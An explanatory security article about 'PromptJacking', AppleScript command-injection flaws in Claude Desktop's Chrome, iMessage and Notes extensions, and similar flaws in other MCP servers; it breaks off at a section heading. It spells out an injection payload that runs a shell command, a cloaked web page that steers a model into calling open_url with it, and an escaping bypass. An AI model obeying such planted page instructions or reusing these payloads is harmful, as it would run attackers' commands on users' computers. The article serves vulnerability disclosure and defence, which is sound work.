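# PromptJacking: the command-injection flaws in Claude Desktop's Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes extensions

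## Claude Desktop extensions at their launch in 2025

PromptJacking is a group of security flaws in three extensions for Claude Desktop, the Mac and PC application for Anthropic's AI model Claude. The extensions, all written by Anthropic, connect Claude to the Chrome browser, iMessage and Apple Notes. Koi Security, a security company, found that an attacker could make them run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic finished repairing the extensions on 28 August 2025. Koi published its findings on 5 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

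### MCP and the path of a tool call

A language model on its own can only take in and produce text. It needs another program to open a web page or send a message, and until late 2024 developers mostly wrote a new connection for each service. On 25 November 2024, in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), Anthropic released an open standard meant to replace these separate connections. Two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created the standard.

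The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application, such as Claude Desktop, to MCP servers, which are programs that offer the application one or more tools. A tool is a named function, such as `open_url`, which opens a web address. Some MCP servers run on the internet, but many are small programs that Claude Desktop starts in the background on the user's own computer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude users see both kinds as "connectors".

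Suppose that someone with a Chrome connector types "Open the Brooklyn library's website in Chrome". Claude Desktop has already asked the MCP server which tools it offers, and has given the model each tool's name, a description and the form its inputs must take. Then:

1. The model reads the user's request and picks `open_url` from the list.
2. It writes a short structured request that contains the tool's name and its arguments, here the library's web address.
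3. Claude Desktop takes the arguments out of this request, may ask the user to approve the action, and passes them to the MCP server.
4. The server runs its own code with those arguments, and Chrome opens the page.
5. The server sends back a result. Claude Desktop adds it to the conversation, and the model reads it and either answers the user or calls another tool.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The model does not see the server's code, only the description it received and the results that come back. The server receives a finished argument without the conversation that led to it, so it cannot tell whether a web address came from the user or from a page the model read earlier.

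Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers "MUST" validate all tool inputs. The requirements for applications are weaker. There "SHOULD" always be a human able to refuse a tool call, and the application should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. In the protocol's guide to local servers, which uses Claude Desktop and a file-handling server as its example, Claude asks for approval before each file operation. This step protects people who read what they approve, but it is a poor substitute for a check in the server, since a user who has asked for a web page expects to see a web address and has little reason to study the end of it.

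### What Anthropic added in June 2025

In their first months, local MCP servers were mostly for programmers. Users had to install a runtime such as Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs), edit configuration files by hand, resolve conflicts between software packages, search the code-hosting site GitHub for useful servers, and reinstall each server to update it. To address these problems, Anthropic launched desktop extensions on 26 June 2025 with the post *Desktop Extensions* (2025). Koi reported the flaws to Anthropic one week later, on 3 July.

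A desktop extension is a zip archive containing an MCP server, the software it depends on, and a file called `manifest.json`, which gives the extension's name, author and tools, the settings it needs from the user, and the way to start it. The user downloads the archive, double-clicks it and presses "Install". Claude Desktop supplies Node.js and updates extensions automatically. Extension files originally ended in .dxt, which Anthropic changed to .mcpb, for "MCP Bundle", on 11 September 2025. Only the name changed, and older files continued to work.

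Anthropic also built a directory into the application, where users could browse and install extensions with "no searching GitHub or vetting code", according to its launch post. Users therefore relied on Anthropic to vet the code. Developers who wanted to be listed had to follow Anthropic's guidelines, test on both macOS and Windows, and submit the extension, which Anthropic's team then reviewed "for quality and security". The post did not explain what the review involved. It described the process only for submissions, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's own extensions went through the same review.

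Anthropic's help page, *Getting started with local MCP servers on Claude Desktop*, invited users to pick from "Anthropic-reviewed tools" and compared the ease of installing them to that of browser extensions. The directory's listings for the three extensions, all made by Anthropic itself, now carry a standard warning to use only connectors from developers one trusts, because Anthropic "cannot verify that they will work as intended".

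Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that extensions "introduce new security considerations" and listed safeguards. Claude Desktop would keep sensitive settings, such as access keys for online services, in the operating system's encrypted keychain. Extensions would update automatically, and users could see which ones they had installed. Companies could also manage extensions through the usual administration systems for Windows and Mac, install approved ones in advance, block particular extensions or publishers, switch off the directory, or run a private one. From 21 August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, administrators of Team and Enterprise plans could also enable or disable public extensions and upload their own.

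These measures are sensible, and automatic updating is especially useful once a flaw is found, because the fix can reach people who never hear of the problem. But nearly all of them govern which extensions get onto a computer and how they stay current. Apart from the protection of stored secrets, none of them limits what an extension can do while it runs.

### Running without a sandbox

A desktop extension runs as an ordinary program without a sandbox, the restricted environment that Chrome uses to keep its extensions from freely reading the user's files or starting other programs. Koi Security built much of its case on this difference. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* reported that a second security company, LayerX, later made the same observation.

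Desktop extensions run as local Model Context Protocol servers. According to the protocol's guide, a local server has the permissions of the user's account, and so "can perform any file operations you can perform manually". The same is true of nearly every program that a person runs outside a sandbox on a Mac, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains. These permissions are broad, but macOS still limits them in several ways, so Koi somewhat overstated them when it wrote that extensions run "with full system permissions" and can read any file and change system settings.

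The oldest limit is file permissions, which stop a user's programs from opening files that the user has no right to open. Another is System Integrity Protection, which since 2015 has protected the core files of macOS even from the most privileged administrator account. The third, and the one people notice, is the set of privacy prompts that Apple calls Transparency, Consent and Control. In *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, Apple states that apps need the user's consent before they open files in Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive or network volumes, and that the user must add an app to a list in System Settings before it can access the whole disk. The Eclectic Light Company's longer list, for the version of macOS current in early 2025, includes contacts, calendars, photos, reminders, the camera, the microphone, screen recording, and "automation", meaning the control of one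 app by another.

This system has two weaknesses as a barrier around a desktop extension. The first is that its inventory omits most of the user's home folder, including the hidden folders where programmers' tools normally keep SSH keys (files used to connect to other computers) and passwords for cloud services. A program running as the user can read those without any prompt.

The other is how macOS decides which app's permissions apply. A background program has no window in which to ask for consent, so macOS traces it back to the app responsible for it. Helper programs normally fall under their parent app's settings, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). An MCP server that Claude Desktop starts should therefore normally share Claude Desktop's permissions. If so, a user who gives Claude Desktop access to the Documents folder for one extension also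 gives the other extensions access.

All three extensions depend on the macOS automation prompt. When an app first tries to control another, macOS shows a dialog with the choices "Allow" and "Don't Allow", as Apple's *Allow apps to automate and control other apps* describes. The user can withdraw the permission later in Privacy & Security settings. The permission covers one app's control of the other, so the dialog does not reappear for each command and cannot distinguish a command the user wanted from one that somebody else inserted.

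### The three extensions

Koi counted more than 350,000 downloads across the three extensions, which were at the top of the directory. Their listings, Anthropic's *Control Chrome*, *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) and *Read and Write Apple Notes* (2025), include eighteen tools in all. The table groups the tools by whether they mainly fetch information or take an action.

| Extension | Tools that fetch information | Tools that act |
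|---|---|---|
| Control Chrome | `get_current_tab`, `list_tabs`, `get_page_content` | `open_url`, `close_tab`, `switch_to_tab`, `reload_tab`, `go_back`, `go_forward`, `execute_javascript` |
| Read and Send iMessages | `search_contacts`, `read_imessages`, `get_unread_imessages` | `send_imessage` |
| Read and Write Apple Notes | `list_notes`, `get_note_content` | `add_note`, `update_note_content` |

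Some of these tools are powerful even when they work as intended. `execute_javascript` runs code inside a web page, and `send_imessage` sends a text in the user's name. But each of the eighteen is meant to do a specific job in one application, and none is meant to run arbitrary commands on the Mac.

The extensions' MCP servers are separate programs from Chrome, Messages and Notes, so they need a way to send those applications commands. macOS has a standard mechanism for this, and AppleScript is Apple's scripting language for using it. Control Chrome uses the AppleScript commands that Chrome supports. The other two extensions use what their listings call macOS automation features, and Koi found that their servers also put their inputs into AppleScript. AppleScript is a natural choice for a Mac program, though it ties the extensions to the Mac because it does not exist on Windows. But AppleScript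 can also pass a line of text to the shell, the part of the system that runs typed commands, so a server that builds AppleScript carelessly puts far more at risk than the one application it was meant to control.

The iMessage extension's listing is labelled "Added March 2026" and the Notes extension's listing "Added August 2025", but neither label can be the date of first release, because Koi reported flaws in both extensions on 3 July 2025. The Notes listing also describes permission prompts for Messages and Contacts in the same words as the iMessage listing, which looks like a copying mistake.

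Control Chrome, which controls the browser from outside, is also easy to confuse with Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that runs inside Chrome, where it reads pages and clicks on them. Koi's report concerns Control Chrome. Anthropic introduced Claude in Chrome as Claude for Chrome on 26 August 2025. It began as an experiment and reached all paying subscribers in beta on 18 December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. That release also let people start a task in Claude Desktop and have Claude carry it out in the browser, which made the two products more similar in use.

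### Command injection and prompt injection

Command injection is a flaw in which a program treats text meant as data as part of a command. For example, a trophy shop's order form might read "Engrave this name:" followed by a blank. If a customer writes "Anna Smith. Then make five more, free of charge", a worker who obeys everything on the form makes six trophies. In software, this usually happens when a program pastes outside text into a ready-made command and a character in that text, such as a quotation mark, ends the data early, so that the rest is read as instructions. The standard remedy is escaping, which marks such characters so that they count as plain text. Koi called command injection one of the oldest and best-understood kinds of software flaw. The US National Security Agency, in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warned that flaws which let outsiders run code "can easily arise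 in MCP environments", and classed them under the long-established catalogue entries for command and code injection.

Prompt injection targets the model instead. An attacker puts instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though the user had written them. Models usually ignore such instructions, but they have to judge from context which words carry the user's authority, because the user's request and the web page both reach them as text in one conversation. AppleScript has fixed rules for where a piece of quoted text ends, which programmers can rely on, but models have no comparable rule for separating the user's instructions from a stranger's.

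With the Control Chrome extension, Claude could read a stranger's web page and then write the argument for `open_url`. The extension inserted that argument into AppleScript.

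## The flaws Koi reported in July 2025

### A quotation mark in a web address

Koi Security's *PromptJacking*, the post that made the flaws public, prints the faulty line from the Chrome extension:

```
tell application "Google Chrome" to open location "${url}"
```

All of this is AppleScript except `${url}`, which marks a blank in a JavaScript template. When Claude calls `open_url`, the extension fills the blank with the address the model has written, and macOS runs the finished line. If the address is `https://example.com/courts`, the line becomes:

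```
tell application "Google Chrome" to open location "https://example.com/courts"
```

Chrome opens the page and all is well. But the extension did not check the address, and it did nothing about quotation marks inside it. Suppose the model passes on a longer argument that starts with the same address:

```
https://example.com/courts" & do shell script "touch /tmp/flag.txt" & "
```

With this in the blank, the line becomes:

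```
tell application "Google Chrome" to open location "https://example.com/courts" & do shell script "touch /tmp/flag.txt" & ""
```

The `touch` command creates an empty file, and `/tmp` is a folder for temporary files. Koi's proofs of concept (harmless demonstrations that a flaw is real) created a file with this name. Koi did not publish the command it used, but `touch` is the obvious choice. Any other shell command in the same position would also run.

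A string in AppleScript runs from one double quotation mark to the next, as Apple explains in its notes on `do shell script`. A quotation mark inside the string needs a backslash before it. Here the template supplies the mark before `https` and the one at the end of the line. The first quotation mark in the argument therefore ends the address early, and AppleScript reads the words after it as part of the program. The last mark in the argument pairs with the template's closing mark to make an empty string, `""`. Without the argument's last mark, the line would end in an unfinished string, and AppleScript would reject the whole line.

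The ampersand joins two values. Apple's *Operators Reference* gives the example `"dump" & "truck"`, which produces `"dumptruck"`. In the altered line, the value to the right of the first ampersand comes from `do shell script`, which runs a line of text as a shell command and returns whatever the command prints. AppleScript therefore has to run the command before it can join the two values.

The command runs before Chrome does anything because `open location` needs a complete address, and AppleScript has to run the shell command to build it. AppleScript waits for the command to finish, then adds its output to the address. Since `touch` creates the file but prints nothing, the address is just `https://example.com/courts`, and Chrome then opens the page the user expected.

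Apple notes that the shell command always runs under the process running the script, whichever application the script addresses. Although the line begins by addressing Chrome, the command therefore runs outside the browser and its sandbox, where Chrome's own defences do not affect it.

By default, such commands have the permissions of the user's own account, like the extension itself, so Koi's statement that they ran "with full privileges" goes too far. According to Apple, a command runs as root, the account with the most power over the system, only if the script also contains the phrase "with administrator privileges", and the user normally has to enter a password.

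The fault could survive ordinary testing because web addresses rarely contain a bare quotation mark, which browsers write as `%22`. An extension with this line in it would open every normal page correctly. To notice the fault, a programmer would have to try a hostile address or recognise the pattern in the code. Still, Koi was right to be surprised by such a familiar fault in a finished product.

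### How an outsider could reach the extension

The extension runs on the user's own Mac and takes its requests from Claude Desktop, so an attacker cannot send it an address directly over the internet. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes the same obstacle for another MCP server, which runs commands for Amazon's cloud service. The paper notes that attackers can get around this obstacle if they can influence something the model reads.

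Koi's scenario does this with a web page. Someone who has the Chrome extension asks Claude, "Where can I play paddle in Brooklyn?" Then:

1. Claude searches the web and reads some of the results. One of them is a page that the attacker owns, or a legitimate page that the attacker has broken into.
2. The attacker's server looks at the user agent, the label by which a program identifies itself when it requests a page. People with ordinary browsers get an ordinary page. Claude gets an extra passage, which says that to show the user where to play, it should open a certain address in Chrome. The address looks like a map of courts in Brooklyn, but a quotation mark and a shell command follow it.
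3. The model treats the passage as part of the answer to the user's question. It calls `open_url` and writes the attacker's address as the argument.
4. The extension pastes the argument into its AppleScript line, and the command runs. In this version the command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs that too.

The model writes the argument, and the extension runs it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the same division, with prompt injection shaping the tool call and command injection happening in the MCP server. If the model had ignored the instructions on the attacker's page, this attack would have failed, but the extension would still have been vulnerable. Escaping the quotation mark in the extension would have stopped the shell command even if the model had followed those instructions, although Chrome might still have opened the attacker's page.

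The passage on the attacker's page is mild for a prompt injection. The request would fit the user's question, since a map of courts is a reasonable thing to show a person who wants to play, and the passage contains no instruction to forget earlier instructions or hide anything from the user. But the address contains the words "do shell script", followed by a command to download and run a program, and a model could well recognise that this does not belong in a web address. One would have to test whether the plausible request or the suspicious address has more effect on a given model.

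Checking the user agent helps the attacker hide the passage from people who might report it, but the attack doesn't require it. If Claude read the page through Chrome instead, with the extension's `get_page_content` tool, the request would carry Chrome's user agent. The attacker would then have to include the passage in the page for every visitor, perhaps in text too small or too pale for a person to see.

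A simpler attack needed no prompt injection. Koi granted that nobody would type a malicious command into Claude by hand, but people do paste links. If a user copied a long malicious link from an email and asked Claude to open it, the model would have been following the user's own request, and the extension would still have run the command. This attack is closer to ordinary phishing because it requires tricking the user, but it does not depend on how well the model resists instructions from strangers.

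### The conditions for an attack

The Brooklyn attack needed several things to go the attacker's way at once:

- The user had a Mac and had installed the Chrome extension in a version that Anthropic had not yet repaired.
- Claude retrieved the attacker's page. Attackers can push a page up the search results or break into a popular site, but they do not control who asks which question.
- The model obeyed the page and chose `open_url`.
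- The model copied the address exactly. If it had written `%22` in place of the quotation mark, or dropped the odd-looking end of the address, the command would not have run.
- The user approved the tool call, or had already switched approval off for that tool.

Koi did not discuss the last condition. It wrote that "the user would never notice anything unusual", which could be true only if the user saw no approval prompt or accepted it without thinking. How easy the attack was therefore depended a good deal on how approval worked in 2025.

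Anthropic's launch post for desktop extensions did not list approval among its safeguards. On its help page about installing them, Anthropic told users in August 2025 only that a new extension would "automatically be available in your conversations". But desktop extensions are local servers, so the approval prompt described in the Model Context Protocol guide should have appeared when Claude tried to open a page in Chrome.

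Users could turn the prompt off, however. In May 2025, Anthropic's *About Custom Integrations Using Remote MCP*, a help page for servers that run on the internet, described an "Allow always" button and advised people to press it only for "a server and tool that you trust to run unsupervised". *Claude Auto-Approve MCP*, an outside developer's add-on for Claude Desktop, describes an "Always approve" button added in an update on 1 May, apparently of the same year. The developer warned people not to use the button because it had replaced a choice that lasted for one chat and could not be undone.

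The advice to rely on trust would have misled many careful people about `open_url`. The tool came from Anthropic, was listed near the top of the company's own directory and appeared only to open web pages. A user deciding which tools could safely run unsupervised might have picked it first. Anyone who let it run that way would have had no prompt between the attacker's page and the shell command.

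Attackers could not use Claude's Research feature to get around the permission prompt. Anthropic noted on the same help page that the feature could not yet use local MCP servers, and the three extensions were local. Research would otherwise have suited an attacker well, because it could call tools without asking each time and read many web pages written by strangers to answer a single question.

The shell command was not disguised, so users who did see a prompt had a real chance to stop the attack if the prompt showed the whole address and they read all of it.

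### What Koi demonstrated

Koi Security showed that the flaws let an attacker run commands on a Mac. Each of its proofs of concept ran a shell command that created `/tmp/flag.txt`. Koi reported the flaws through HackerOne, a platform where businesses receive reports from security researchers, and says Anthropic verified them. Anthropic then changed the code. There is no good reason to doubt that the flaws were real and allowed remote code execution, which means running programs on someone else's computer from a distance.

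Koi gave less evidence for the web-page attack. It illustrated the attack with code for a simulated attacker's server and described what Claude would do when it read the page. It did not say whether its proofs of concept started from a web page, a request typed into Claude or a direct call to the extension, and any of these would have left the same file. It did not name the model version, give a success rate or report any attacks on real users.

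The Chrome extension was certain to run a malicious address once it received one, but the published evidence does not show how often Claude would have delivered one in the summer of 2025. A success rate would have been useful, because susceptibility to such attacks differs between models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested a related attack, in which an attacker's text makes a chatbot fetch addresses that are supposed to be off limits. They ran the same application with seven models, and the attack's success rate varied substantially between them.

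Koi printed code only for the Chrome extension. It stated that the iMessage and Apple Notes extensions had the same fault, but did not say which of their tools or arguments were vulnerable. The text of a message or note is the natural guess, but people often use quotation marks there, and without escaping, an ordinary message containing them would often have caused an error. Perhaps users did run into such errors, or perhaps the fault was in a field where quotation marks are rare, such as a contact's name.

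Koi did not explore text messages as a way to deliver the instructions. The iMessage extension lets Claude read incoming texts, and anybody who has a person's phone number can send one. An attacker could in principle have texted the instructions to someone and waited for them to ask Claude for a summary of unread messages. That would have been easier to aim at a chosen person than a page in the search results. But nobody has shown that it worked, and it is just as uncertain whether Claude would have followed the instructions.

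### How serious the flaws were

Koi says Anthropic rated all three flaws 8.9 on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. That is the top of the "high" band, since "critical" starts at 9.0. The title of Koi's post nevertheless calls the flaws "critical". Infosecurity Magazine used only "high". Underhill (2025), in *PromptJacking*, a report for the trade site eSecurity Planet, used both words and described a path to "full system compromise". Both articles relied on Koi's post, so they do not add independent evidence.

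A difference of a tenth of a point matters less than what the score measures, which is mostly how much damage a flaw can do and how hard it is to exploit in principle. It does not estimate how many people an attacker would have caught. Koi published the score without the separate ratings behind it, so outsiders cannot tell how Anthropic accounted for the approval prompt or for the chance that the model would ignore the page.

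According to Koi, an attacker could steal SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser cookies, copy private code, take screenshots, record keystrokes, and install a backdoor, a hidden program that lets the attacker come back later. Screenshots would have been harder to take because macOS shows a privacy prompt for screen recording. Stealing keys alone could have caused serious damage, since a developer's keys can open an employer's servers as well as the developer's own.

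The number of people at risk is harder to judge. Koi's total of more than 350,000 downloads presumably counts a person who installed all three extensions as three downloads, and some people must have downloaded an extension and never used it. In August 2026 a catalogue run by the security company Pluto recorded 548,330 installs of Anthropic's Control Chrome alone, but most of those may date from after the repair, so the figure is little help in estimating how many people had the faulty version.

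Koi also sells companies protection against risky extensions and other software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. That may help explain why the title uses the word "critical" and why the post dwells on stolen passwords and passes over the approval prompt. Koi's commercial interest is no reason to distrust the technical finding, which anyone who knows AppleScript can check against the printed line.

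## The repairs, and the same fault in other MCP servers

### From report to repair

Koi Security reported the flaws on 3 July 2025. Anthropic assessed the report and began partial fixes between 14 July and 14 August, then released full fixes on 28 August, 56 days after the report. Koi confirmed on 19 September that the fixes worked, and published its findings on 5 November, almost ten weeks after Anthropic released the full fixes.

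Eight weeks is a respectable time, since researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw, but it is less impressive for a change this small. Koi did not explain what the partial fixes had left vulnerable.

Anthropic does not seem to have announced the repair. Koi's post gives no CVE number, the identifier for a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Monachus Solutions' *Zero-Click Remote Code Execution in Claude Desktop Extensions* (2026), a security advisory about a later finding, has a table of MCP incidents that lists CVE numbers for several of them but only a severity score for PromptJacking.

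The lack of an official notice made little difference to most users, because their extensions updated automatically. It mattered more to companies, whose security teams use CVE numbers to search their computers for faulty software. A company that had uploaded its own copy of an extension would not have been officially told to replace it.

### Which version contains the repair

Koi says version 0.1.9 of the extensions fixed the flaws. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop extensions enabling Remote Code Execution* correctly told users to update the extensions to that version. Monachus Solutions wrongly gave it as a version of Claude Desktop itself, which is numbered separately and had reached 1.7196.0 by 12 May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Desktop changelog*. Anyone who compared the application's version with 0.1.9 would have thought they were safe,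 even if their extensions were still vulnerable.

A catalogue entry from August 2026 is harder to explain. Pluto Security (2026) listed Control Chrome at version 0.1.6, almost a year after Anthropic had supposedly released 0.1.9. There are several innocent explanations:

- Koi gave one number for three extensions, and Anthropic may have numbered them separately.
- Pluto may have recorded the version when Control Chrome joined the directory on 6 August 2025 and never refreshed it. The entry's field for the date of the last scan is empty.
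- Anthropic may have restarted its numbering.

Anthropic's own directory pages show no version numbers, so they can't resolve the question. Koi checked the repair directly, which is much better evidence than a number in another company's catalogue, so the entry is no reason to think the flaw came back. But users can't tell from the number alone whether their copy of Control Chrome is safe. A programmer can check by unzipping the extension and reading how it builds its AppleScript.

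### How escaping stops the malicious address

According to Koi, the repaired extensions escape their inputs before they run any AppleScript. The malicious address that created `/tmp/flag.txt` contains four quotation marks, and escaping puts a backslash before each of them:

```
tell application "Google Chrome" to open location "https://example.com/courts\" & do shell script \"touch /tmp/flag.txt\" & \""
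```

AppleScript now reads everything between the template's own two quotation marks as a single string, so the ampersands no longer join anything and `do shell script` is only text at the end of a web address. Chrome may fail to find the page, but no command runs.

The server must also escape backslashes, which is easy to forget. Suppose it escapes only quotation marks, and an attacker writes `courts\"` where the earlier address had `courts"`. The server adds its backslash and produces `courts\\"`. AppleScript reads the two backslashes as one literal backslash, so the quotation mark ends the string. The attacker must then write the rest without quotation marks, but can still include text by having AppleScript build it from character codes.

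### Two changes to a public example in April 2026

The public repository for the desktop extension format, `modelcontextprotocol/mcpb` on GitHub, includes an example server called `chrome-applescript`. It controls Chrome in the same way as Anthropic's extension and shares many of its tool names. The repository's guide, *MCPB Examples*, warns that the examples are "NOT intended for production use" and tells developers to add proper security before giving such a server to users. On 17 April 2026 the repository's maintainers accepted two pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that tightened how the example builds its scripts.

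Pull request 230, bryan-anthropic's *fix(examples/chrome-applescript): sanitize tab_id to prevent AppleScript injection* (2026), fixed an injection flaw involving `tab_id`, the number that identifies a browser tab. The example already escaped web addresses, but it inserted `tab_id` into AppleScript without escaping it. Although the example declared `tab_id` a number, the software kit for building MCP servers did not enforce this while the server was running, so any text sent in place of the number went into the script. Seven tools had this flaw, including `close_tab` and `get_page_content`.

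The protocol requires servers to validate their inputs, but the server in this example did not. A model would normally pass a number for `tab_id`, so an attacker would have had to get it both to call the tool and to break the declared format.

The repair converts the input into a whole number before using it. The conversion keeps only the leading digits of `297209590" & do shell script "touch /tmp/flag.txt" & "`, and it stops with an error if the text does not start with a number. The reviewer, tobinsouth, noted that a number turned back into text can contain only digits, a minus sign, a plus sign, a decimal point and the letter e, none of which can end an AppleScript string. This makes conversion more reliable than escaping for numbers.

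Neither pull request says that the extension Anthropic shipped had the `tab_id` flaw. Pull request 230's author tested the repair's behaviour on an unnamed "deployed build" that used the same kind of conversion. If that build was Control Chrome, the shipped extension already had this protection.

Pull request 231, bryan-anthropic's *fix(examples/chrome-applescript): use JSON.stringify for AppleScript string interpolation* (2026), followed within the hour. It replaced the example's hand-written escaping function with `JSON.stringify`, a standard JavaScript function that turns text into a quoted string. The old function escaped backslashes, quotation marks and line breaks, but not tabs and other control characters. According to the reviewer, those were the only characters that could break out of the string, and the old function already escaped them, so the change made the example more robust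 but did not fix a vulnerability. `JSON.stringify` follows the rules of the JSON data format, which differ slightly from AppleScript's, but the reviewer concluded that the mismatch could at worst garble a character or cause an error.

The same pull request made `open_url` reject any address that JavaScript's address parser does not accept as valid. This check would not have stopped Koi's attack, because the parser accepts addresses that contain quotation marks. In the pull request author's own test, an address with a quotation mark in the middle passed the check, and Chrome opened it with `%22` in place of the mark. The malicious address with the shell command would have passed too. A server is better protected if it sends Chrome the parser's cleaned-up version, in which the quotation marks of an ordinary web address have already become `%22`. The check also accepts addresses that start with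 `file:` or `javascript:`, and the reviewer counted it only as an extra layer of defence.

### Keeping the address out of the script

All these methods clean the input and then paste it into a program. A server can also leave the program alone and hand over the address separately. On a Mac, the command `osascript` runs AppleScript, and it can pass extra values to a script that never changes:

```
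on run argv
  tell application "Google Chrome" to open location (item 1 of argv)
end run
```

Here `argv` is the list of values passed to the script, and `item 1` is the address. AppleScript parses the script before it reads the address, so it treats a quotation mark in the address as an ordinary character, and the developer doesn't have to remember to escape it.

An almost identical fault in Anyquery shows the value of this method. Anyquery is a tool for querying apps and online services with SQL, the standard database language. According to the description quoted in releasealert.dev's *julien040/anyquery*, it lets language models connect through MCP. Its plugins for Chrome, Brave, Edge and Safari pasted a web address into AppleScript without escaping it. The flaw, CVE-2026-47252, has a severity score of 9.0, and OSV's *CVE-2026-47252* (2026) lists 0.4.5 as the repaired version.

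Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47613* (2026) reproduces the full advisory, including a demonstration. The attacker's address closes the string and the AppleScript block around it, adds `do shell script "id"` on a new line, and then opens another block so that the rest of the template is still valid. The demonstration used a stand-in for `osascript`, so it showed that the malicious script reached the point of execution but did not run the script on a Mac. The attacker also needed permission to add or change entries in Anyquery's table of browser tabs. A model connected to Anyquery might have given the attacker that access, but the advisory includes no test of this.

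The advisory describes two repairs. The shorter one escapes quotation marks and removes line breaks, but it does not escape backslashes, so `courts\"` would still get through. The safer one passes the address through `argv`, where this mistake is impossible. The advisory doesn't specify which repair version 0.4.5 uses.

Even separate arguments cannot make `execute_javascript` harmless, because the input to that tool is meant to be code.

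### How common the fault is in other servers

Koi warned that the problem went beyond these extensions. It argued that most new MCP servers would come from independent developers, many of whom would rely on AI coding tools and do little security review. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how widespread such flaws were. They collected 39,884 MCP server repositories from GitHub and searched them for command injection and two related faults: path traversal, in which an input reaches files outside the intended folder, and server-side request forgery, in which an input makes the server contact an address the attacker chooses. They excluded tools whose purpose is to run commands.

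Their program first reads a server's code and traces each tool's inputs. If an input can reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs shell commands, without passing through a safeguard, the program marks the tool as suspect. It then starts the server, connects an AI agent to it, and uses a language model to write requests that might get the agent to call the suspect tool with a malicious argument. Monitoring code inside the server records what arrives. If the attack fails, the program rewrites the request and tries again. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only when the attack had a visible effect.

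The scan found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers. About half of the entries in the published list, 34, are command injection flaws. If the same share holds for all 106, the scan found command injection in one to two of every thousand servers.

That is probably an undercount, since some servers would not start without outside services. The program's measured miss rate, 10 of 130 servers with known flaws, is also too low, because the program itself had found the flaws in 67 of the 130.

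*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) used a different method and reached a similar figure. Its scanner flagged command injection in 1.06% of 14,353 servers, but only 17% of these alarms were correct, which lowered the estimate to 0.18%. The scanner also flagged serious problems of some kind in about 16% to 17% of servers delivered in the desktop extension format, against 8% of those from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. These figures are not corrected for false alarms, so the comparison is only suggestive.

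Higher figures usually cover much more than command injection. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers had general security vulnerabilities. *Exposed by Design* (2026) counted 687 tools on internet-facing servers that offered shell commands without access controls, so an attacker who can reach one can run commands without an injection.

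Koi was therefore right that the fault would recur, although few servers have it. The number of affected servers is also a poor guide to how many people are at risk, because one popular extension can reach more users than hundreds of obscure ones. None of these studies tests Koi's suggestion that AI-written code is the cause.

### Whether models pass on malicious arguments

*VIPER-MCP* is also relevant to one condition of the Brooklyn attack, which is that the model must copy the malicious address exactly. One of the confirmed flaws was in `context-sync`, a server with a tool for Git, the program developers use to track changes to their files. The server pasted a file path between double quotation marks in a shell command, much as Control Chrome pasted an address into AppleScript.

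By the third round the program had found the right sequence of characters, but the attack kept failing because the agent escaped the quotation marks and semicolons before it called the tool. The agent passed the path on intact only when the request presented it as text to copy without any change, and the eighth round produced a working attack. A model's tendency to escape special characters is thus a real obstacle, but an attacker can test wordings on a private copy of the server until one works.

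Sun and colleagues also compared models. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered flaws in 83 of the 130 vulnerable servers. When Haiku wrote the attacks, it mostly refused, and no combination of models triggered flaws in more than two servers. Koi's report gives no success rate, and 83 of 130 is the closest figure to one, but it covers all three kinds of flaw and allows repeated attempts. The malicious text was also in the request to the agent, whereas in Koi's scenario it came from a web page, which a model has more reason to distrust.

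### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Like independent developers, Anthropic repeated the mistake, in `mcp-server-git`, its official MCP server that lets a model work with Git repositories, the folders whose history Git tracks. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that the security company found there the same summer.

The flaw closest to PromptJacking, CVE-2025-68144, was in `git_diff`, a tool that compares versions of files. The server passed the model's argument to Git without checking it. Git treats an argument that starts with a dash as an option, so `--output=/home/user/.bashrc` made it overwrite a user's settings file with the comparison. The attack needed no quotation mark and no shell. Sun and colleagues rank passing arguments separately as the strongest defence against injection. That is right for shell commands,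 but the receiving program may still treat an argument as an option. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the repair rejects arguments that start with a dash and checks that the rest refer to something that exists in the repository.

The other two flaws were missing checks on which folders the server could use. A user could set the server to work in one repository, but the server never checked the model's requests against that setting (CVE-2025-68145). Its `git_init` tool would also turn any folder into a repository (CVE-2025-68143). An attacker could have gotten the model to turn the folder that holds SSH keys into a repository and then read its contents into the conversation.

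To run commands, Cyata needed a second tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's Filesystem server or the one built into many code editors. The model would create a repository, write a configuration file that made Git run a script whenever a file was added, and then add one. Cyata's statement that the flaws worked "on any configuration out of the box" is therefore true of reading and overwriting files, but not of running commands. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

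Anthropic handled this case more slowly. Cyata sent its first report on 24 June 2025, nine days before Koi's. The report was closed a day later as "informative", a label for findings that need no fix. On 6 July, Cyata submitted the `git_diff` flaw and a way to run commands. Anthropic reopened the report on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and committed a fix on 17 December, 164 days after the second submission. All three flaws received CVE numbers, unlike those in the desktop extensions.

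## The dispute of 2026 over what connectors may pass to each other

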